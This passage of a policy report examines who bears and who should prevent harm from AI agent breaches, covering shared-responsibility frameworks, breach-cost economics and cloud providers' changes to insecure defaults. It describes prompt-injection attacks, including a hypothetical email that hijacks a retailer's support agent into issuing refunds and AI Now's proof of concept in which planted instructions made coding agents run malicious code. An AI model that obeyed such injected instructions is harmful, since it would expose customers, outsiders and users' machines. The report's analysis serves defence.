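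Outsiders such as the owner's correspondents, or an employer whose code the agent could read, may also have been at risk. The scans count machines, not people, so they can't show how many outsiders were at risk. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances, about 1.4% of its total, to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't mean anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

### What a safeguard is worth

Changing a setting costs almost nothing, but for most hardening measures the cost matters. Baron asked how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login or credentials. Of all respondents, 17% said less than a day, 23% one to three days, 20% four to ten days and 7% more than ten days. The other third didn't know.

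Suppose better credentials for the retailer's support agent take ten days of an engineer's time at $800 a day, or $8,000. As before, a breach would cost the retailer $400,000 and outsiders $1.2 million. If the retailer counts only its own losses, the work is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a breach by at least 2 percentage points. If outsiders' losses are included, half a point is enough. The externality changes the decision only if the true reduction is between half a point and 2 points, so a researcher would need to measure it to within about a point to know whether the retailer was underinvesting because it ignored outsiders' losses.

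Laboratory tests don't measure the effect in that form. The retailer has to know how many attackers will try before it can put a money value on the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 (1.0%) and its best rival (9.2%) in Anthropic's prompt injection tests. The table assumes that each attacker makes fifteen attempts, that the test rates hold for real attacks, and that only the first breach in a year causes a loss.

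| Attackers a year | Chance of a breach at 1.0% | Chance of a breach at 9.2% | Value of the safer model to the retailer | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.2% | $33,000 | $131,000 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 85.5% | $269,000 | $1,076,000 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | $3,000 | $11,000 |

The safer model is worth most when attacks are moderately frequent. With 500 attackers a year, at least one will almost certainly succeed against either model, and the retailer would do better to limit what a successful attacker can do. A $50 cap on refunds would do that without changing the success rate, so its benefit would not show up in a comparison of success rates.

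Deployers could estimate the missing number, how often attackers try, by recording their agents' failed tool calls. Pooling these records across many firms would show which row of the table is realistic.

### A firm's breach cost and society's loss

The total losses to everyone affected are harder to establish than the deployer's alone. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million in 2026, and $5.89 million for prompt injection attacks on an organisation's AI. The second average comes from few organisations, at most about 34, since Emerging Europe notes that the two most common types of AI incident each made up 27% of the total and prompt injection was not one of them.

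Both averages include only what the breached organisation lost. IBM's method counts the costs of investigating the breach, notifying people and responding, plus lost business. A customer's stolen savings count only if the organisation reimburses the customer.

Adding outsiders' losses to IBM's figure would give the wrong total, because some of a firm's costs are another party's gain. Suppose the retailer suffers a smaller breach with the following effects, in thousands of dollars:

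| | Retailer | Customers | Competitors | Government | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repairs | −200 | | | | −200 |
| Fraud and wasted time | | −400 | | | −400 |
| Compensation | −100 | +100 | | | 0 |
| Profit lost to competitors | −150 | | +150 | | 0 |
| Fine | −50 | | | +50 | 0 |
| Total | −500 | −300 | +150 | +50 | −600 |

The retailer's cost would be $500,000 under IBM's method. Adding the customers' original loss of $400,000 would give $900,000, which is 50% more than the true total of $600,000.

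The customers are still out $300,000, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether they deserve more compensation. But the retailer already faces $500,000 of the $600,000 loss when it sets its security budget, so its incentive falls short by only $100,000. Reporting the customers' $300,000 as the externality would overstate the retailer's reason to underspend, while counting only the retailer's costs would miss the customers' loss.

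Scaling up IBM's figures would not give a reliable estimate of the harm to outsiders. IBM left out breaches of fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records when it calculated its 2025 average breach cost, and it warns against using its cost per record for breaches of millions of records. Breaches that large probably account for much of the harm to outsiders, since they expose the most people.

Choi assumes ratios of outside to private loss that imply outsiders bear 23% to 60% of the total loss, depending on the industry. Neither IBM's study nor the surveys of deployers can narrow that range, because their researchers questioned only people at the organisations running the systems.

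### Asking the people who were harmed

A researcher could instead start with the people whose data a breach exposed. Some of them would have suffered fraud anyway, so the researcher would have to compare the exposed group with similar people whose data stayed safe. Suppose 3% of the exposed group lose money to fraud in a year, compared with 2% of the others. If the breach exposed 10,000 people and each additional victim lost $500 that nobody refunded, the outside loss from fraud would be $50,000.

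Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,800 people in each group. Most breaches are too small for such a study, so researchers would have to combine many of them. They would also need to wait, because a criminal might not use the stolen details for a year or more.

Losses to businesses are easier to measure. Each of the 700 or so organisations that the Drift thefts may have affected could report how many hours it spent checking logs and replacing passwords. Surveying 50 of them would give a far better figure than a guess of 40 hours each. The 50 should be chosen at random, since firms that volunteered would probably be those that lost the most time.

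To work out what deployers should spend, researchers would also need data on agents that were never breached, including their permissions, their safeguards and the number of people they could harm. Without this data, researchers can describe how bad breaches are but can't estimate how much any safeguard reduces their number.

Breach notices are a practical place to start measuring the outside cost, because companies already have to find and contact many of the people affected, and filings in Maine record how many there were. A regulator could have an independent researcher survey a random sample of those people a year later about money lost, hours spent and refunds received. The survey would probably underestimate the outside loss, because it would miss breaches that nobody discovered and people who received a fraudulent message from a hijacked agent but were never in its records.

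## Does a shared-responsibility model cover harm to outsiders?

Breach notices can show who was harmed, but not which company should have prevented the harm. When several companies run parts of one system, the technology industry usually assigns that responsibility through a shared-responsibility model, a published division of security duties between a provider and its customers.

The shared-responsibility model comes from cloud computing. If the retailer rents a server, the cloud provider secures the building, the hardware and the software that lets many customers share one machine. The retailer secures its own data, accounts, settings and applications. The split depends on the type of service. A retailer that rents a bare server also has to look after the operating system, while one that buys a finished email service mostly decides who can log in and what to store. Microsoft divides responsibility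 for AI in the same way, so customers who bring their own model have the most duties and users of its Copilot assistant have the fewest.

The software reseller SoftwareOne (2026) argues that dividing responsibility worked in cloud computing because the layers were separable. It still took years of practice, contracts and court cases before most customers knew where their duties ended. An agent's layers are harder to separate. For example, the malicious email about the kettle arrives through the retailer's inbox, changes the output of the provider's model and does its damage through the payment company's tool.

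When responsibilities are unclear, companies can easily dismiss a problem as someone else's. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a writer from a security research company complains that AI vendors almost always answered its reports with "It's not our problem". The vendors considered prompt injection outside the scope of their security programmes. The article doesn't say how many vendors or reports were involved, so this is only an anecdote. Several organisations have since tried to define who is responsible for what.

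### Who answers for an agent

The recent schemes agree that several companies have to act. They differ on whether any one of them answers for the result.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project with contributors from companies such as Cisco, Intel and Meta. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) splits an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. CoSAI wants exactly one party to be accountable for each component within a layer. Which party is accountable for the agent's overall behaviour depends on how independently the agent works.

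The Cloud Security Alliance makes one party accountable for all of an agent's actions. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five supply-chain roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the "orchestrated service provider" that supplies the platform connecting models to a company's systems, the application provider and the AI customer. The retailer is an AI customer, and also an application provider if it builds its own agent. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (June 2026) extended these roles to agents, because a list of 247 control objectives written for ordinary AI services didn't cover agents that delegate work to other agents or use tools across company boundaries. The model added an "Agent Owner", most obviously the deployer, who bears ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and can't pass it on.

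Model developers have been less specific. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes four parts of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. Anthropic warns that a weakness in any of them can undermine the others, but does not say who is responsible for each. The Frontier Model Forum lists developers, deployers, makers of tools and harnesses, users and "third party entities", which are the websites and merchants that an agent deals with. The Forum suggests these third parties may be able to help with defence by detecting what an agent has authority to do, but it proposes nothing to help them if the defence fails.

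### The support agent, line by line

CoSAI's framework is detailed enough to test on the retailer's case. Suppose the retailer hired a contractor to build its support agent on a framework maker's platform, using a provider's model and a cloud host's servers. CoSAI distinguishes the party accountable for a component from any party responsible for doing the work.

| Duty | Who is accountable | What is unclear |
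|---|---|---|
| Making the model resist malicious text | Model provider | How much resistance is enough |
| Filtering incoming email | Model provider for content filters, contractor for input checks | Which filter should have caught the kettle email |
| Deciding which records the agent may read | Retailer | Little |
| Enforcing that decision | Contractor | Who is at fault if the retailer never asked for one order per lookup |
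| Capping refunds | Contractor, though the framework maker has "primary responsibility" for controls on tools | Which of them should have built the cap |
| Managing access to the payment service | Retailer, with the platform provider doing the work | Who answers for a token stolen from a vendor's storage |
| Isolating the agent from the host's other customers | Cloud host | Little |
| Stopping the agent in an emergency | Retailer for the policy, with the contractor building the switch | Little |
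| Compensating customers and strangers | Nobody | Whether anyone has to pay |

Most of the overlaps concern the attack that matters most. CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data, and divides accountability among four parties. This division should speed up repairs because each company knows which of its controls to examine. It is less useful for deciding who caused the breach, because all four controls had to fail or be missing.

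Another gap is that the deployer grades the agent's independence, and the grade affects who is accountable. CoSAI's scale runs from L0, for agents that only provide information, to L5, for agents that make decisions across several areas without supervision. At L0 and L1, a person starts every action, and the end user or the deployer is mainly accountable. At L3, a person actively monitors the agent, and the contractor answers for its behaviour. At L4, people handle only the exceptions, and the framework maker shares accountability with the contractor, which is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule of one accountable party. A retailer whose staff glance at the refunds once a day could reasonably choose L4, making the framework maker partly accountable without asking it.

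OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a platform storing a customer's credentials must protect them, and that the customer must limit the access those credentials give. In the Drift thefts, this would make Salesloft responsible for the stolen tokens and each customer responsible for how much access those tokens gave.

### People outside the contract

The last row of the table is empty because CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to the law, contracts and companies' own policies, and lists consumer privacy as out of scope. It gives users of an AI system some duties, such as following the rules of use and reporting anything odd. The customer with the broken kettle therefore has a small role in the scheme, but the person who once received a gift from the shop has none.

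CoSAI advises companies to write consequences into their contracts with each other. The retailer's contract might require the contractor to pay a quarter of the retailer's losses after a breach. A customer's only contract is with the retailer, which wrote it. The gift recipient has no contract with anyone involved, generally can't enforce anyone else's, and may never find out which companies ran the agent.

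The contract also does nothing about the externality. If the contractor takes on $100,000 of the retailer's $400,000 loss, the two companies together still stand to lose $400,000. They still do best jointly by spending $50,000 on security, although $150,000 would be best for everyone. Even if they divided the duties perfectly and each did its part at the lowest cost, they would spend only $50,000 unless somebody made them count outsiders' losses.

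Real divisions of responsibility are seldom perfect, and clarifying them can protect outsiders too. If the retailer assumes that the contractor has limited each lookup to one order, and the contractor assumes that the retailer wanted full access, neither puts the limit in place. Both would want to fix this once they noticed. Vercel's customers were in a similar position if they didn't know that some of their stored secrets had weaker protection unless marked "sensitive".

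The schemes also give buyers specific evidence to request from suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a questionnaire for suppliers and a public registry of their answers. CoSAI lists evidence that customers should request, including attack test results from model providers and instructions from framework makers for overriding the agent. It wants deployers to test that override every three months when people approve or supervise the agent's work, and to test the off switch of a more independent agent monthly or after each deployment. If one large customer persuades a framework maker to build a reliable off switch, all the maker's other customers get it too, which also helps protect the people their agents could harm. But buyers will mostly ask for what protects them. A retailer, for example, has more reason to ask about fraudulent refunds than about messages its agent sends to strangers.

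CoSAI's framework gives outsiders no rights, but it might still help one who sues. A court deciding whether the retailer took reasonable care could look at what the industry's own documents expected of it. The Agent Owner role would be particularly helpful, because an injured outsider would have one company to pursue and wouldn't need to work out which of five suppliers had failed. But CoSAI published the framework as guidance, outside its formal standards process. Companies that sell AI also helped to write it, so a court that treated it as the full measure of reasonable care would be letting the industry set its own standard.

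### Who can prevent each failure most cheaply

A shared-responsibility model can be clear and still assign a duty to the wrong company. Lawyers and economists often look for the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. For AI agents, which party that is depends on the failure.

Prompt injection has two least-cost avoiders, because preventing the attack and limiting the damage are different jobs. Suppose 5,000 deployers use the same model, and better training would cost the provider $5 million, or $1,000 per deployer. If each deployer instead had to spend $8,000 on filters for the same improvement, the total would be $40 million, so the provider should do the training. But no amount of training is known to remove the risk, and the retailer can cap refunds at $50 for far less than it would cost the provider to make the model's judgement perfect. The Frontier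 Model Forum similarly distinguishes models, which fail in ways that are hard to predict, from limits on tools and on the agent's surroundings, which can be deterministic, meaning they work the same way every time. The deployer sets most of those limits.

Responsibility for excessive permissions usually falls on the deployer, which knows what the job requires. The payment company can't tell whether a particular shop's agent needs to issue refunds of $500. But the deployer can choose narrow permissions only if the tool offers them. If the payment company sells only a token that allows everything, adding a refund limit once would be cheaper than having thousands of shops build their own.

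A developer can secure exposed interfaces, such as the OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach from the internet, with less total effort than the owners can. Each owner can close a panel in minutes, but every owner has to be told. If 20,000 owners each needed ten minutes to learn about the danger and change the setting, they would spend about 3,300 hours. A developer could change the default in a few days at most, and cloud companies eventually made such a change for storage that customers kept exposing. The owner is still the least-cost avoider when they open the panel deliberately, since the developer could stop them only by taking the option away from people who use it safely.

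Identifying the least-cost avoider doesn't give that company a reason to act. The model provider, the payment company and OpenClaw's developers may all have less connection to the injured stranger than the deployer does, and bear even less of the loss.

### A flaw that deployers can't repair

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that deployers are being asked to manage a defect they didn't create and can't remove. Its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov tested a use that companies often advertise by asking a coding agent to check third-party software for security problems. Instructions planted in that software made the agent run malicious code on the user's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack, published on July 8, 2026, worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three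 different models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. This proof of concept shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed.

AI Now, like David C, argues that the flaw is inherent in how current models work. Deployers can give an agent less freedom, but AI Now thinks they will still struggle to fix the flaw completely. It doesn't expect human approval to solve the problem either. It therefore advises against any agent that reads untrusted material and can also run code or reach security-critical systems.

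The providers emphasise what deployers control. OpenAI writes that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards are "not a guarantee" and urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environment they give an agent. Neither company can see how many addresses a retailer's database holds.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A deployer that can't repair the model can still keep it away from most of the customer records. It can also decide not to use an agent at all, as AI Now recommends for sensitive work, and under either position that decision is the deployer's. Holding deployers responsible for it seems fair as long as the provider has told them how often attacks succeed, because they can't decide well from advertising alone.

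The providers' argument is weakest for products they build themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI supply both the model and the harness for the coding agents that AI Now attacked, so they also choose the starting permissions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. This mode lets the agent take many actions without asking the user, though users can change the setting.

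### Competition among deployers

If only the provider can improve the model, its reasons for doing so matter a great deal. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells one AI model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit sold is:

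a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the firm's. The cost that no training can remove is a, while b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. A higher β means training reduces them faster. The provider's training is less relevant to each firm's work than the firm's own, so ρ is between 0 and 1. The accident term has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves for security breaches.

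Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. With five firms, closely substitutable products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, Tsoy's formulas give each product nearly twice the safety training that would be best for industry profit. That is also about 9% more than would be best for the companies and consumers together, ignoring any direct harm to consumers from accidents. More competitors don't always make products safer, because each additional firm also reduces the others' profits, and with them the return on safety.

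The provider may do too little training, because its training helps every firm but it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. If it has half the bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and firms pay by subscription and also train the model themselves, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms then make up the shortfall, so their products are just as safe, but each pays separately for work the provider could have done once. If AI Now is right that deployers can't fix prompt injection with their own training, they can't make up the shortfall, and the provider's low investment leaves everyone less safe.

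Tsoy also finds that when a regulator moves part of the existing accident costs from deployers to their provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. This result assumes that the companies bargain freely over both fees and safety, which a small retailer buying access at a list price can't do.

The model covers fairly minor errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. It doesn't include attackers, and in its main version the deployer bears all the accident costs, through fines or damage to its reputation. It therefore can't show whether competition protects outsiders, whose losses the deployer doesn't bear.

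In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. If training can reduce all of this harm, and the harm is as large as the firms' own reducible accident costs, the same five firms would go from 9% too much safety training to about 20% too little. If training could not reduce most of the harm, the best response could be to sell less of the product, and the ideal amount of training could even fall. Tsoy also assumes that harm grows in proportion to sales. That assumption fits bad advice from a chatbot better than a breach of the retailer's support agent, which could expose every gift recipient in the database even on a day with no sales.

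## What happened when cloud providers changed insecure defaults?

A provider can sometimes protect thousands of customers at once by changing a default setting. Cloud companies have done this several times, usually after customers had lost data. These cases help show how much a safer default can improve security when customers' incentives stay the same.

### Storage buckets that anyone could read

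Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out storage in units called buckets. A retailer might keep its product photos in a public bucket and its customer records in a private one. Companies have often made buckets of private data public by mistake. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that such breaches go back more than 15 years and that medical and financial records were still leaking in 2025. SANS, a security training company, observed that people almost always blame the user for a breach in a public cloud.

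Despite their reputation, AWS's storage buckets were always private by default, according to its *Heads-Up*, but nothing stopped customers from making them public by mistake. In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, which rejects any attempt to make a bucket public until someone removes the block. AWS turned it on for new buckets that customers created on its website, but not for those they created with their own software. In *Advanced Notice* (2022), AWS promised to extend the block to every new bucket, and AWS (2023) completed the change between April 5 and 28, 2023, more than four years after introducing it.

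Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, checks the settings of thousands of its customers. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the share of buckets with the public-access block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share open to the public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Most of the newly covered buckets would probably have stayed private anyway, and some of the open ones are open on purpose. The block mainly prevents future mistakes, so its benefit may take years to appear in these figures.

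Microsoft made a similar change for new storage accounts on Azure, its cloud service, in November 2023. Datadog found that the share of Azure containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6%. The new default did not apply to existing accounts, so it alone could have halved the share only if the number of containers had roughly doubled. Some owners probably also closed old containers to the public, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

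### Capital One and the credential service

A program on a rented virtual machine often needs credentials, for example to read a storage bucket. AWS provides a local address on each machine where software can collect temporary credentials. Only software on the machine can use that address, but an attacker may be able to trick a public-facing program there into requesting the credentials and passing them back. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and it is another case of a confused deputy.

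In 2019 a former AWS employee used this method on the American bank Capital One and reached the personal data of more than 100 million people. Info Nexus' *How the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model Divides Security Duties* blames the bank alone, because it had misconfigured a firewall and AWS's own controls worked as designed. Rich (2024), in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, thinks AWS was partly responsible, since the protections it added later could have reduced the risk. Adding them later doesn't prove that AWS had been careless, and Rich doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing. But Datadog notes that Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protections by default, so a safer default was at least practical.

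AWS released a safer version of its EC2 Instance Metadata Service in November 2019. The new version requires a program to send a special request for a token and then include the token in every later request, according to PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services*. A program that an attacker has tricked into fetching a page usually can't complete the first step. Customers had to switch off the old version themselves, on each machine. AWS's announcement, quoted in inks' *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019), described the old version as "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it.

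Three years later, 93% of machines still accepted the old version, according to Datadog's *State of AWS Security*. AWS then changed the defaults one part at a time. It enforced the safer version by default on Amazon Linux 2023, a popular operating system. In late 2023, InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of machine would accept only the safer version unless the customer re-enabled the old one. In March 2024, AWS added a setting that applied to all of a customer's future machines in a region.

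By September 2024, 32% of machines in Datadog's sample enforced the safer version, and about half did a year later. But 70% had used only the safer version in the two weeks before the 2024 count, so their owners could apparently have enforced it without breaking anything. At least 38% of all machines therefore still accepted the older version even though they hadn't used it in those two weeks. Like the exposed OpenClaw panels, this is fairly good evidence of underinvestment, because enforcing the safer version would have taken little effort. These figures don't show how many thefts it prevented.

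### Snowflake's optional second factor

In 2024 criminals logged in to customers' accounts at the data-storage company Snowflake, using passwords that malware had stolen from computers outside Snowflake. Mandiant counted about 165 affected organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. They included the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster. The accounts didn't require multi-factor login (a second proof of identity), and some of the passwords were several years old, CyberScoop reported. The criminals extorted more than $2 million, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which doesn't include any losses to the people whose data was stolen.

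Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* blames the customers for neglecting their credentials. Runtime's *The Snowflake breaches are exposing the limits of cloud security's shared-responsibility model* agrees that Snowflake did nothing wrong under the shared-responsibility model. Customers were responsible for multi-factor login, but until July 2024 Snowflake gave them no way to require it, so they could only ask their employees to turn it on. The affected customers could still have restricted logins to trusted locations, but they had not.

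In June 2024, Snowflake promised to develop a plan to require stronger protection, and that October it made multi-factor login the default for new accounts. It then planned to block password-only logins for everyone by November 2025, but it temporarily withdrew an early step and revised the timetable after customers complained that it was too complex. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives October 2026 as the new final date. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which companies use to share data with outsiders.

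The main difficulty was automated software, which can't answer a request for a second factor. *Action Required* (2026), a notice from Keboola, whose data tools connect to Snowflake, explains that such software has to switch from passwords to cryptographic keys, and warns that any job still using a password will fail once enforcement reaches the customer's account. The change would have blocked the method used in 2024, because customers with multi-factor login were safe from the stolen passwords, according to Runtime. But the change took more than two years, partly because customers had built working systems around the old setting.

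### Microsoft's security defaults

Microsoft has the best figures on what a default can do. In 2013 it began requiring a second factor for consumer accounts, but business customers controlled their own settings, so it tried persuasion first. Microsoft (2023) reports what followed:

| Microsoft's approach | Share of business users with multi-factor login |
|---|---|
| Promotion of a paid option, up to 2017 | 0.7% |
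| Free for all customers from 2018 | 1.8% after a year |
| On by default for new organisations from 2019 | Over 25% |
| On by default for many existing organisations from 2022 | Just over 37% by 2023 |

Early estimates of how many customers used stronger logins depend on how usage is defined. Weinert, who directed identity security at Microsoft, gave about 9% as the most optimistic estimate in *Introducing security defaults* (2020). The pandemic also pushed companies towards stronger logins, but Microsoft attributes more than half of its 2023 usage, over 18 percentage points, to the default settings. Making stronger logins free added about one point.

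More than 80% of new organisations and 94% of existing ones kept the setting. Inertia probably doesn't explain all of this, because multi-factor login interrupts users and they notice it. If most organisations had earlier declined it because the drawbacks to them outweighed the benefits, many would have turned it off again. They more likely had never considered it. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, says many of them had no security experts, and often no IT staff. The results somewhat overstate how widely organisations would accept the change, because Microsoft started with those that didn't rely on older software incompatible with it.

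Organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromises than those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and Romero, 2023) also found a large effect among individual accounts. It estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99.22%, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Many organisations without the defaults protected themselves in other ways, which could explain why the 80% figure is lower. All these figures come from Microsoft's own data.

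Weinert also wrote that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked multi-factor login. Like IBM's figure for missing access controls, this has to be compared with the share of all accounts that lacked it. If that share was three-quarters, as was roughly true by 2022, Weinert's figure would imply that multi-factor login reduced the risk of being hacked by about 99.7%, close to Meyer and colleagues' result.

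Microsoft later removed the choice for its most sensitive functions. From October 2024 it required a second factor from anyone managing Azure through its website, and from October 2025 it began to require one for changes made with other tools. Customers could postpone the second requirement until July 2026 but could not opt out. Microsoft exempted government clouds and, more importantly for agents, programs that log in under their own identity.

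### How long existing customers waited

All four changes reached new customers or new systems first, because changing a setting on a running system can break it.

| Protection | Default for new customers or systems | Existing customers or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Block on public buckets | April 2023 | No change |
| Safer credential service | In stages from late 2022 | No change unless the customer acts |
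| Snowflake's multi-factor login | October 2024 | Due by October 2026 |
| Microsoft's security defaults | October 2019 | In stages from mid-2022 |

The delay left many people unprotected. When Microsoft extended its defaults to older organisations, Weinert expected them to cover another 60 million accounts. On AWS, 42% of machines launched in the two weeks before Datadog's 2024 count enforced the safer credential service, compared with 10% of machines more than a year old. A company that sets up a system and forgets about it will probably keep the old setting and probably won't notice a break-in.

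Microsoft moved many existing customers to its new defaults. It chose organisations that had never changed their security settings, warned their administrators, and let them delay for 14 days or refuse. AWS could probably do something similar. Datadog used AWS's own logs to identify the machines that no longer needed the old version of the credential service, so AWS could find them too, warn their owners and switch the old version off.

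### Why providers moved when they did

Concern for reputation best explains the timing of the changes after the two famous breaches. Rich argues that headlines name the cloud provider even when a customer made the mistake, so the provider shares the blame regardless of how its published policy divides security duties. AWS released its safer credential service within months of the Capital One breach, and Snowflake promised a plan while the thefts were still in the news. Vercel's quick change to its default for stored secrets fits this pattern. But concern for reputation led AWS to offer a safer option much sooner than it led AWS to make that option the default.

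A provider can also save money by making customers safer. After Microsoft required a second factor for consumer accounts, the share of users who could recover a forgotten password without help rose from 16% to more than 90%, and customer retention improved by more than 5%. Some Microsoft teams had expected users to hate the change. Runtime describes the same fear elsewhere in the industry, where product teams that want easy sign-ups tend to win arguments with security teams. Despite its good results with consumers, Microsoft didn't change the default for businesses until six years later.

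Large customers both encouraged and resisted stronger defaults. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* justifies ending password-only logins partly by citing many customers' demands for rigour, but customer complaints also helped delay the change.

Governments put pressure on providers, mostly informally. After the Capital One breach, US Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon about request forgery, which experts had warned of for years. Rich notes that a US government review board criticised Microsoft for charging extra for security tools that would have reduced the risk of attacks. Snowflake presented its 2025 deadline as part of a voluntary pledge to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. But Runtime wrote in July 2024 that Snowflake had not adopted CISA's programme, and by then Snowflake had already promised a plan. The pledge probably didn't prompt Snowflake's commitment, though it may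 have strengthened it, and Snowflake still missed the deadline by almost a year. Legal bans on insecure defaults would put more pressure on providers than a pledge can.

None of these pressures makes a provider pay for outsiders' losses. The threat to its reputation comes closest, but that works best when the victim is well known. A bank's breach puts its cloud provider in the news, while a leak from a small retailer's support agent may get no attention.

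### Shared fate

Google Cloud says the shared responsibility model "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security, because customers have to understand every service and setting they use. It proposes "shared fate", in which the provider takes an active part in its customers' security by supplying secure defaults, ready-made configurations and continuing advice, and by working with insurers that offer cover to its customers.

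Chuvakin (2023), a security adviser at Google Cloud, makes the company's case in *Why Shared Fate is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk*. He questions the usefulness of a model that gives customers duties they lack the skill to perform. Customers are often unsure who should adjust the default settings, and the division of responsibility becomes harder to follow when resellers and contractors are involved. Microsoft's figures support his point about skill, since years of advice achieved far less than changing one default.

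Google Cloud shares less of its customers' risk than the name "shared fate" implies. Customers are still responsible for their data and access rules, and the insurance comes from other companies. Google Cloud's own defaults have also fallen short. Datadog found in 2024 that a third of Google Cloud's virtual machines had sensitive permissions through a default account, down only slightly from 37% a year earlier. The arrangement also covers only the provider and the customer. Someone whose address is in a customer's database benefits from better defaults, but has no claim on either company if the address leaks.

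### Which agent protections work like the bucket setting

AWS could tell customers that most applications don't need public access to their storage buckets, so a single safe setting that blocked it suited nearly everyone. Many agent protections lack this advantage. The retailer's support agent, for example, has to read strangers' messages, look up orders and send replies. A default that removed any of these abilities would make the agent useless, and no setting removes prompt injection.

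| Protection for an agent | Would one default suit most deployers? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel closed to the internet | Yes | Remote users need a private connection |
| Login required on model servers | Yes | Very small |
| Short-lived tokens | Mostly | Older connections need rebuilding |
| Narrow permissions | Only as a starting point | Engineering time and lost functions |
| Limits on where the agent can send data | No, it depends on the job | Blocked tasks |
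| Human approval | No, it depends on the stakes | Staff time and delay |
| Resistance to prompt injection | No such setting exists | Research and training by the model provider |

Closing panels and requiring logins by default is very similar to making storage buckets private by default. The safe setting is known, as in OpenClaw's ordinary installation, and the exceptional deployers who need a different setting can choose it deliberately.

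Short-lived tokens resemble Snowflake's change more than AWS's. They suit most new agents, but a deployer may have to rebuild existing connections. Multi-factor login can't replace them because an agent has no phone to approve a login with. Microsoft requires multi-factor login but exempts programs with their own identities, and it advises customers to move automated work to such identities. The requirement therefore protects the person who administers an agent but not the agent's own credentials. Snowflake's switch to cryptographic keys removes weak and reused passwords, but a thief who copies a key can still use it.

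Current defaults for AI services are often the riskier option. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Azure automatically creates long-lived keys with each new AI resource, and that 97% of organisations using the service leave this unchanged. By comparison, 17% of organisations using Amazon's Bedrock and nearly half of those using Google's Gemini service use long-lived keys. These figures aren't fully comparable with Azure's, because an Azure customer may have a key without using it. But a thief can still steal an unused key, and Azure's customers would have fewer of them if they had to request one.

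The analogy starts to fail with permissions. In 2024 Datadog found that 17.6% of AWS machines had excessive access to data, and that 10% of the connections customers had set up for outside vendors let the vendor read everything in the account or take over the account. Providers couldn't fix this with one setting, because the right access depends on what each machine or vendor does. Agents pose the same problem, and the access they need is harder to predict.

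A default can force the deployer to make a decision. A payment company could give each new agent a refund limit of zero and require the retailer to enter a figure. A hurried retailer might still enter $10,000, but nobody would grant unlimited refunds by forgetting to set a limit. AWS's block on public access works similarly, since customers must remove it before they can make a bucket public.

A default requiring human approval is harder to sustain. Microsoft's customers kept a setting that interrupts people mostly when they use a new device or do something sensitive. A retailer whose staff had to approve every refund would have a much stronger reason to switch approval off.

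The protections that do resemble the bucket setting address much of the harm known so far, including the token thefts at Drift and Vercel and the hijacking of exposed models. They would achieve more if providers made them the default soon. In September 2026, 16% to 23% of the organisations Datadog studied on each major cloud used that cloud's AI services, up from 11% to 17% a year earlier, so most potential deployers have not yet built anything around the current settings. If providers wait, more agents will be left on the old settings, like the buckets created before April 2023, which AWS did not change.

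## Should secure defaults be required by law, and of whom?

Cloud companies took years to change risky defaults voluntarily, and mostly left existing customers' settings unchanged. A law could set a deadline for everyone, but it has to specify who must act. An agent's maker chooses its default settings, and the deployer can change them. The company that hosts the agent or connects it to the internet can often see when something has gone wrong.

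### Britain's ban on default passwords

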